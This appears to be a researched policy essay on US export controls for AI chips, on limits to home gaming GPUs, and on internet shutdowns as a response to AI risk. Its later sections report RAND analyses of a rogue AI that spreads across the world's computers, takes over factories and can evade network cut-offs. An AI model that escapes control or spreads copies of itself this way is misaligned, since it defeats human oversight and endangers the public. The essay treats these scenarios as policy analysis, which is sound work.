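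These are simulations, but such a trade already existed on a small scale. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards with more memory or reshaping them to suit data centres, and that resellers were stockpiling them. It judged that Chinese groups were probably using such cards for small and medium-sized AI work. Whether anyone would build a large data centre from them depends mostly on China's own chip industry. If Chinese factories can make enough chips of similar speed and the software is good, gaming cards offer little advantage except in the short term.

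IAPS recommends keeping the legal distinction between consumer and data-centre products for now. The distinction is crude because it depends on marketing, but chip designers can work around a purely technical definition, and IAPS knew of none that they couldn't work around. It wants BIS to monitor where gaming cards go and to refuse the exception to companies on US blacklists and for any future card that is highly suitable for large AI projects. It also asked Congress to approve BIS's request to raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million. It recommends that manufacturers void the warranty on gaming cards suspected of data-centre use, withdraw support from their owners and make the two product lines more distinct.

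IAPS's purpose throughout is to keep computing power from China, and none of this would limit how many cards an American may own. The request for more distinct products could still affect American buyers, because a manufacturer that weakened AI functions in its gaming cards might do so for every country.

### What the Chip Security Act covers

Congress has been working on a bill to track exported chips, with the stated aim of stopping smuggling to China and other adversaries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill followed a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed its AI model with restricted Nvidia chips.

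Accounts of the bill conflict because its text changed a good deal as it moved through Congress. The Senate text of May 2025, US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers everything in 3A090, the export category for advanced AI chips. That category includes any chip that scores 4,800 or more, so it includes the RTX 4090 and 5090. By June 2026 the bill's House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, was offering a text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that leaves both cards out.

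| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product categories | 3A090, 4A090, 3A001.z, 4A003.z and successors | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related codes, for data-centre products only |
| High-end gaming cards | Covered on export | Excluded |
| Proof of location | A location check built into every product | Audits, signed statements, signal timing or another approved method |
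| Products inside the US | No duties | No duties, stated expressly |
| Disabling a chip | Orders a study of ways to alter chips that someone acquired illegally | Doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year for the final rule |

The exclusion came late. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 revision, already allowed several ways to prove location but kept the original product categories. The June 2026 text excludes non-data-centre products in both its definitions and its rules of interpretation. It also requires the Commerce Secretary to keep adjusting the covered list so that only data-centre products stay on it. An RTX 5090 is clearly excluded, but a workstation card that Nvidia sells in both a desktop and a server version would be harder to classify.

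Press reports in 2025 that the bill covered gaming cards were therefore accurate about the text at that time. The claim that it would track gaming computers in American homes was wrong under either version, because the duties begin when somebody exports a product or transfers it abroad. Under the 2025 text, an imported RTX 5090 owned by a gamer in Germany would have had a location check, and the Commerce Department could have recorded the card's location and current user. Nvidia might also have found it simpler to ship the same software on cards for the American market, though the bill didn't require that.

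### How location verification would work, and Nvidia's objection

Only one method in the June 2026 text uses the chip itself to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives 0.8 milliseconds after the message was sent, the round trip was at most 160 km, so the chip is within 80 km (50 miles) of the server. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem nearer. The method is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which house it is in.

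Nvidia responded to such ideas by saying, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued that a mechanism that lets an outsider control a chip also gives hackers something to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* made a similar objection. Trade associations added that nobody had tested the technology on a global scale, and that timing checks cannot work in the many data centres that keep their machines off the internet.

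The longest reply is *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The paper argues that a timing check needs only a software update and cannot read what a chip is computing or switch it off. It says owners of offline data centres could use audits instead, and cites working prototypes on the H100 and Nvidia's own admission that such software is "technically feasible to develop".

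The reply is convincing on feasibility, and Nvidia has since weakened its own case. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in late 2026 Nvidia told specialist cloud companies outside the US to install software that can report their processors' locations for government audits.

Two of the Action Fund's other claims go further than the bill. It says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors, but the passage it quotes says only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require them. The June 2026 text also leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law intact. The Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but both the 2025 and 2026 texts allow the department to verify where exported products are and to keep a record of each one's location and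 user. This power would let the department monitor buyers of AI chips abroad, but it doesn't cover American gamers.

### The bill's status in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

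Supporters then tried to pass the measure faster by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the measure would join a package of amendments to the Senate version. By November, that version included the measure and two other bills on chip exports to China. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

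In early December, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Eastland's anonymous sources said the bills had changed very little. The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but Congress had not yet published or passed the final text. The exclusion for gaming cards was also provisional, because the sponsors could have settled on different wording.

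### The Commerce Department's chip rules of 2026

While Congress was trying to tighten controls, the administration loosened one. It approved sales of certain advanced chips to China in December 2025, and BIS published the conditions in January 2026. For chips up to roughly the level of the H200, an improved H100, the agency would judge each licence application individually instead of presuming it should be denied.

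The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm that they are no faster than their specifications claim. To protect American customers, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay their orders, and it may not ship China more than half the volume it ships to US buyers. The stated aims were national security and American technological leadership. According to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences by late 2026.

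The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened controls again. BIS said the rule would ensure that its restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad to an earlier surge in chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or about twenty other countries access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports this threshold and adds that linked data centres count together. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning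 sign. A data centre with chips already installed must apply for permission if it starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that the rule's threshold of 12 million points equals about 750 H100s. High-end gaming cards share the H100's export category, so a data centre full of them would seem to count as well. At 6,704 points each, about 1,790 RTX 5090s would reach the threshold. The rule doesn't apply to home computers. Its effect on importers of gaming cards in Brazil and the four Asian countries with the new licence requirement depends on whether the exception for consumer products applies there.

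The rule was due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* gave the start date as 90 days away, but that appears to be the deadline for data centres already serving such companies to get a licence.

The legal basis for restricting remote access may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which implies that it once doubted it had any. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies.

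### A shop's form and a manufacturer's limit on mining

A retailer has imposed one control on gaming cards within the United States. In October 2026, a manager at the electronics chain Micro Center in Tustin, California, wouldn't complete the sale of a workstation with an RTX 5090 until the customer signed an "Advanced Computing Product Purchaser Declaration". According to Tom's Hardware's *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge*, which relies on the customer's Reddit post, the form asks for the buyer's name, address, government photo ID, phone number and email, the actual user if different, where the card will go and what it is for. Buyers also promise not to send the card out of the country.

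No law requires Americans to fill in such a form to buy a graphics card. Micro Center gave no reason for it, and other customers said nobody had asked them to sign one. The most likely explanation is fear of liability, since a seller breaks export law if it makes a sale that it knows will lead to an illegal export. Resellers had reportedly been buying used RTX 5090s in bulk for cash, and in March prosecutors had charged three people over a scheme to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware to China. The form's pledge is stricter than the law because it rules out export to any country, including those for which no licence is needed. The form is a weak tracking tool because it doesn't record the card's serial number, so nobody could use it alone to trace a card found in Shenzhen to its buyer. State laws that protect the ownership of computers limit governments, so they wouldn't stop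 a shop from asking these questions.

Nvidia's 2021 mining limit was also a private decision, although it affected far more people. Cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it offered miners a separate product line. Its software detected the calculation used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency for GPU mining, and roughly halved the card's speed at that task without affecting games. Miners defeated the limit within about a year, as described earlier.

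A limit on AI training would be harder to design than the limit on Ethereum mining, because mining was a single, fixed calculation that software could recognise, while training a model uses much of the same arithmetic as running one. The RTX 5090 D avoids this problem by slowing all AI work, which keeps its score under the export limit but still lets an owner train a model more slowly. Both examples show that a manufacturer can sell millions of people a card with a built-in restriction without any government registering the owners.

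### Rivalry with China as the purpose

The government measures are about China, so they are weak evidence that Washington is restricting gaming cards because it fears an AI catastrophe. An AI system that escaped human control would be as dangerous in the United States as in China, so a policy against that risk would have to cover American data centres. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act exempts all products inside the United States. It also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, subject to further conditions. The January conditions permit sales to China as long as American buyers come first. These choices are consistent with trying to win an AI race but hard to reconcile with a plan to slow AI down.

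The November rule restricts who may rent certain US chips from abroad and puts no limit on what an American company may build with them. The National Law Review's account of the rule calls these chips "US Super Intelligence semiconductors", which could mislead readers into thinking the rule is a response to the dangers of superintelligence.

The two purposes overlap among supporters. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm exists because of catastrophic risk and backs the Chip Security Act, but its published case for the bill concerns smuggling, exports and competition with China. The group may expect location checks to be useful later in an agreement to limit AI, and proposals such as MIRI's draft need reliable ways to find and count chips. That would explain why some people who fear AI support the bill, but it doesn't change what the bill does. If the government began controlling chips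 to prevent catastrophe, it would probably limit large American data centres first. Bills such as the Sanders-Casar ban propose such limits, but Congress has not passed them.

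## The safety argument for limiting home hardware

The export rules that reach gaming cards are about rivalry with China, so a government that wanted to limit home hardware because of AI risk would need a different justification. Advocates of chip limits mostly write about data centres. To extend their case to homes, someone would have to defend five premises:

1. Some AI systems could cause a catastrophe.
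2. Building or running such a system takes a great deal of computing.
3. Home hardware could supply a large enough share of that computing to matter.
4. A government could enforce a limit on home hardware.
5. The limit would prevent more harm than it caused.

The first two premises also support limits on data centres, while the third applies only to homes. Any limit has to be enforceable, and its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks, but the evidence on both requirements looks very different for a few hundred industrial sites than for millions of homes.

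The second and third premises are hard to satisfy together. The more computing a dangerous system needs, the less a home can contribute. If it needs very little, one or two gaming cards may be enough, and no published plan would take those away. A cap on home hardware is therefore useful only if the smallest dangerous system needs more than a couple of cards but no more than private owners could gather.

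### The danger and the computing it takes

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the main supporters of the first premise. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which likened the risk to nuclear war. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has dismissed such warnings, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, calls the comparison with nuclear war a debated view that might become a consensus after, for example, a terrorist attack that used AI.

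They give two examples of global dangers: AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and people could lose control of it. The two probably require different amounts of computing. A single copy of a capable model might give one person dangerous help with a pathogen, whereas an AI trying to take over would presumably run many copies of itself at once.

There is strong evidence that computing power is essential for building leading models. The amount developers use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new ways of linking distant computers let developers combine scattered chips but don't reduce the computing a model needs. The evidence is weaker for running a finished model. Baker and colleagues concede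 that a leading model may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

### Training a leading model on home computers

The main obstacle to training a model on pooled home computers is communication between them. Developers usually train several copies of a model at once on different data, and after every step the copies exchange corrections so that they stay identical. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates how long each exchange would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, it would take about eight days. Training takes roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

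One remedy is to exchange corrections less often. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each participant trains a copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps before combining the changes with everyone else's. This cuts the traffic as much as 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Participants can also compress what they send. Another remedy is to split the model, so that each computer holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. A gaming card can then help train a model far too big for its own memory.

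Pluralis Research, a company that wants to train AI on pooled hardware, tried the splitting approach in public. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The developers cut the model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times while the run continued. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, and the finished model was nearly as good as one trained in the usual way.

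This is good evidence that home hardware can train a language model over the internet, but the model is small. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took 6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11), or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report a run about 18 times larger and call it the largest collaborative run of its kind. But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are data-centre chips. The resulting model scores about as well as the largest Llama 2 from 2023.

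Epoch AI put the largest internet runs of 2025 at about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. That implies roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which gives these shares:

| Run | Hardware | Training computing | Share of Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | At least eight B200s per participant | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
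| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.005% |

The shares would be smaller against a leading model of late 2026, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

Scaling up the Pluralis run gives a rough idea of how many people it would take to train a leading model at home. Grok 4's training used about 19,000 times as much computation. Finishing in 100 days would take 330 × 19,000 × 40 ÷ 100, or about 2.5 million machines, if efficiency didn't fall. Kryś and colleagues note that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Plan A's estimate is much higher, at 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices, partly because an average phone or laptop is much weaker than a gaming card.

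Training across many participants' machines would probably also be less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight under the DiLoCo training method wastes about a third of the computing, and extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a conventional one. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes practical obstacles, including firewalls, incompatible software and the lack of a single operator controlling all the machines.

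Decentralised training has been growing about 20-fold a year, however, and Epoch AI calculates that it would catch up with the leading companies in five and a half years if both kept growing at their current rates. To test whether that is realistic, it looked at other projects that pooled hardware. Folding@home, at its peak computing power, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could train a leading model today. Epoch AI thinks such runs are technically feasible but doubts that anyone will assemble enough computing power to catch up this decade.

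Improving an existing model is easier than training a new one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. Separate machines can make these attempts with little communication between them, and the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 of them to improve an open model of 32 billion parameters. Home hardware would therefore matter sooner if a downloaded model needed only some further training to become dangerous.

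A limit on cards per person would do little about any of this, because each participant needs only one card. All 330 machines in the Pluralis run could have belonged to people who complied with a limit of two. Governments would have to regulate the joint project, as MIRI's draft agreement does by counting chips together when their owners network them for one job. For now, these projects usually have an operator that governments could regulate. Pluralis, for example, runs a central service that decides which machines may join. Kryś and colleagues worry about future projects in which participants coordinate directly and nobody can halt the training. No project had fully achieved this by mid-2025, but some developers were aiming for it.

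### Running finished models at home

Home computers are much closer to the leading companies at running models than at training them. Longterm Wiki summarises an Epoch AI measurement from 2025 that compared the models small enough to run on one RTX 5090 with the best models of any size. For each of four tests, the lag is how much earlier the leading models had reached the same score:

| Test | What it measures | Lag |
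|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average over several tests | 6 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions from many subjects | 7 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two answers | 12 months |

The lag was short partly because hardware improved. An RTX 5090 can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters, compared with 28 billion on the previous generation. But developers may have tuned small models to do well on tests, in which case the real lag is longer. The tests also consist largely of short questions. A small model that answers them as well as last year's leading model could still be much worse at working alone for hours, and many of the worries about hacking and loss of control depend on that ability.

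*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues) cites a study of about a million real questions to chatbots. Models with up to 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, correctly answered 88.7% of them. The rest included unusually hard reasoning problems, and requests for help designing a weapon would more likely fall into that group than among everyday questions.

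Owners with more cards can run larger models. DeepSeek-V3, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 336 GB. Eleven RTX 5090s have enough memory for that and cost about $22,000 at launch prices. MIRI's draft would require monitoring only for clusters of 38 or more of these cards, so it wouldn't stop anyone from running such a model. A limit that did would probably have to cover people with fewer than a dozen cards.

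In 2026, the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, because it feared that people could use it for hacking and terrorism. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government lifted the ban after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Alexander, the blog's author, expected open-weight models to become as capable as Fable within 6 to 12 months. Developers can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models in the same way, because these models run on users' own machines. Models as capable as Fable would at first need at least several graphics cards, but small models have been catching up quickly.

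The premise that home hardware matters is plausible for running models, but it doesn't follow that governments should limit that hardware. Anyone who runs a leading open-weight model at home depends on a company that trained it in a data centre, at a cost that Alexander puts at $100 million or more for the most recent ones. A government that wants to keep such models out of homes could regulate the few companies that release them. After the release, it would have to deal with everyone who owned a suitable computer. Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models applies before the release.

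Home computers could also matter because there are so many of them. Dunnmon and colleagues estimate that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs that can run AI, and that together they have 30 to 40% as much capacity for running models as the country's data centres. They want Americans to use this idle capacity, but a rogue AI that spread copies of itself could in theory use it too. The estimate is rough, and the share has probably fallen, because the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cap on ownership wouldn't reduce this capacity much, since hardly any of these machines has more than one or two GPUs.

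### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap, as the example of the 96 gaming cards showed, but estimates of how quickly vary considerably. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which means the need falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, near the middle of that range. Estimates for running models vary even more. Dunnmon and colleagues report that better models raised the performance that local devices get from each watt 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year. Alexander says the price of using AI falls by 98% a year, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition.

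For a worked example, take the limit of 10^24 FLOP above which MIRI's draft would ban training. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, it will be 3^5 = 243 times lower after five years. To keep blocking the same models, governments would have to lower the limit to 10^24 ÷ 243, or about 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. One gaming card that does 6.7 × 10^13 useful operations a second, the assumption used earlier, could finish a run of that size in about two years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

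| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit required after five years | Time for one gaming card to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 25 years |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 years |
| 5.3 times | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 6 weeks |

If governments left the limit at 10^24 FLOP, a legal training run in five years could, at the middle rate of improvement, produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, about half of Grok 4's total. These figures probably overstate what home users could do, because some improvements are only useful in very large runs. A cap on computing might also slow the improvements, since researchers need computing to test new ideas.

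Some critics of Plan A doubt that compute limits would be enough, even if governments kept lowering them. They expect researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to train a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Tracking large clusters would then no longer prevent someone from building one. These critics want to restrict the sharing of research, whereas Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models.

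One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that sudden leaps that work with far less computing than the leading models use have been rare. Its writer would worry more if there were reason to expect extra research of that kind under Plan A. A limit can also be worthwhile even if it eventually fails. If it held developers to a hundredth of the computing that a dangerous system needs, better algorithms would close the gap in about four years at Ho and colleagues' middle estimate of the rate of progress, and in three to eight years across their range. Supporters of a delay want to use that time for safety research.

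Limits on home hardware would add to this delay only if data centres were already under strict limits. The gaming card in the example does about 2.1 × 10^21 operations a year, roughly 1/240,000 of the total used to train Grok 4. Even if the computing needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, it would take about eleven years before one card could train a model like Grok 4 in a year. Faster cards would shorten that, but companies with unrestricted data centres would have built far more capable systems in the meantime, so regulating gaming cards first would delay the developers who are furthest behind.

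### Enforcing a limit on a hundred million PCs

Large AI sites are few and easy to spot. Epoch AI lists more than 500 large computing clusters used for AI, and it tracks AI data centres through satellite images and building permits. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the very largest sites, which use several gigawatts of power, are straightforward to track. By contrast, Dunnmon and colleagues cite an Nvidia count of more than 100 million PCs and workstations with its RTX graphics, and estimate that 20 to 25 million of them are in the United States.

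Dunnmon and colleagues assume that an average AI-capable PC has about 7.5% of an H100's speed. On that basis, inspecting one data centre with 100,000 H100s would cover as much computing power as inspecting 1.3 million homes with one such PC each.

A government could avoid searching homes by limiting sales, since only a few companies make graphics cards. But a sales limit wouldn't affect the cards people already own, and owners can resell those privately. To find out who has more than the permitted number, the government would need a register or home searches, and either would intrude on people's privacy.

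Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones could mean intruding on consumer hardware. Many of their methods would also work poorly on a small scale. Inspectors who check samples or estimate computation from power use can't easily tell a small violation from a measurement error. Whistleblower programmes need enough employees that one of them might report a violation, and a person running many gaming cards at home may have none.

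Limits are also easier to evade on a small scale, because owners can divide their hardware among several places or people so that each part stays below the limit. Companies could do something similar by splitting a large training run among several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. They think regulators might detect this if providers shared information about their customers and network traffic, but households keep no such records.

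If regulating the leading AI companies proved insufficient, governments could regulate other data centres before turning to homes. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI lab, used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest belonged to cloud companies or ran other kinds of AI, such as the systems that recommend videos and advertisements. All of it was in data centres, where inspectors could find it far more easily than in homes.

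### Weighing the harm prevented against the cost

How much harm a home limit would prevent depends on what it adds to other controls. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays far behind the leading companies and defences improve in time.

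A limit of several dozen cards would not burden most people, but it would prevent little. People could still run a small model on one card or a large one on eleven, or contribute one card to a joint training run. The limit would affect private owners with bigger collections, but they could often do the same work with fewer cards in more time, or rent computing from a cloud company. To prevent much more, a government would have to set the limit at a handful of cards or restrict how people use them.

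A limit that strict would do much more harm. Gamers, film-makers and researchers would lose hardware they mostly use for harmless purposes. Home AI also has benefits. In the study that Dunnmon and colleagues cite, sending easy questions to small local models and only the hard ones to a data centre cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%, compared with sending everything to the data centre. Local models also keep sensitive questions on the user's own machine and continue to work when a cloud service fails. Kryś and colleagues add that cheap models owned by many people could stop a few companies from gaining too much power.

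Limits on data centres seem likely to cost less than limits on home hardware. Alexander, who supports limits on data centres, guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States. A small number of large companies would bear most of that burden.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely could still argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify taking away most people's spare graphics cards. They would have an even stronger reason to start with data centres and open-weight releases, where the same enforcement effort would affect far more computing. Baker and colleagues accept that leaving out small-scale uses is a gap in their approach, but also see it as an advantage because it limits how far governments could overreach.

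## Shutting down the internet to stop a runaway AI

An internet shutdown would be a response to a dangerous AI that already exists or has spread, whereas a limit on hardware has to work before then. No government appears to have adopted a plan to cut off the internet for this reason. A study from the think tank RAND concludes that a shutdown would do severe damage and probably wouldn't stop the AI.

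### What counts as a shutdown

A shutdown takes everyone in an area offline, including hospitals, banks and people who have never used AI. News reports about an AI "kill switch" often mean something much narrower:

- Switching off a data centre stops the AI programs in one building, along with anything else its customers run there.
- Disconnecting one network, such as a university's, separates it from the rest of the internet. Its own computers can still reach one another.

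Both measures are far easier to carry out than shutting down the internet, as is blocking a single site. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers a local cut-off "technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable, but a global one almost impossible. Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the kinds of AI incident seen so far.

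An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that gives the model instructions and memory and acts on its answers. If OpenAI cuts off the model, the harness can connect to one from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen therefore argues that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop a runaway agent. But a shutdown would not stop an agent whose harness runs on the same machine as an open-weight model, because both can keep running without a connection.

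### RAND's study of cutting global connections

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread across the world's computers or is about to. It can affect physical as well as digital systems and survive without human maintenance. Officials have already concluded that it is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. Vermeer asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global effect. He excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

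The paper assesses an internet shutdown as a last resort for that emergency. It doesn't recommend a shutdown or a standing restriction on the internet. Vermeer said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

He looks at three ways of cutting global connections. One is to interfere with routing. The internet is made up of many thousands of separately run networks that share information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all stopped sharing this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of these carriers at once, and many are foreign companies. Monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might reverse it automatically, and a capable AI might set up its own routes.

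Another option is to attack the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more feasible, because American organisations run most of the directory's top level and organisations in allied countries run the rest. It would take effect slowly, though, because many other computers keep copies. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for human convenience.

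The most thorough method is physical disconnection. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks swap traffic, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect them all in time. Disconnecting only the busiest sites would slow traffic badly and might isolate some regions, but satellites and private links between companies would still carry data.

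Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's other two options also have serious problems. One is to set off nuclear explosions at high altitude, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that might destroy electronics. The pulses might also wreck power grids, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The other option is to release AI tools that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work but highly speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

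Vermeer's assumptions weaken the case for a shutdown. A shutdown that many governments had agreed on and rehearsed would face fewer obstacles than one Washington improvised alone, and Vermeer accepts that planning beforehand could open up other options. He recommends such planning, but mostly for local, regional and national responses, and concludes that the lack of good tools makes prevention even more important.

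### How officials responded in a simulated attack

RAND has also tested how people might decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

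In the first turn, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had established that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

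The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Essential partner |

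The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help with an emergency shutdown. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In every run, players questioned whether the government could shut down computer-controlled machines en masse, and they wanted a way to switch off only the riskiest ones. They also asked which infrastructure to unplug first and what the side effects would be. In two runs, they raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

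The exercise is good evidence that uncertainty about the attacker could delay or misdirect a shutdown. It is weak evidence on whether a shutdown would work, because the players chose policies without testing them against a simulated AI. The organisers also identified the attacker for the players after a week. A real government might wait longer for an identification, or get a wrong one.

### The case for having the power anyway

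A supporter of shutdown powers could accept Vermeer's objections and still argue that, if an AI threatens everyone and other measures have failed, even an incomplete shutdown that gains a few days could be very valuable. This is true only if the AI depends on the network, the shutdown comes early enough, officials can tell a real emergency from a false alarm, and society can get through the outage.

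An AI needs a network to spread and to coordinate its copies, so a slower network would hold it back. DeepSeek-V3, compressed to 336 GB, takes about four and a half minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit link between data centres, but more than 12 hours over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. But copies that have already arrived can keep running. In the exercise's second turn, a shutdown would have left the agents inside the factories they had taken over.

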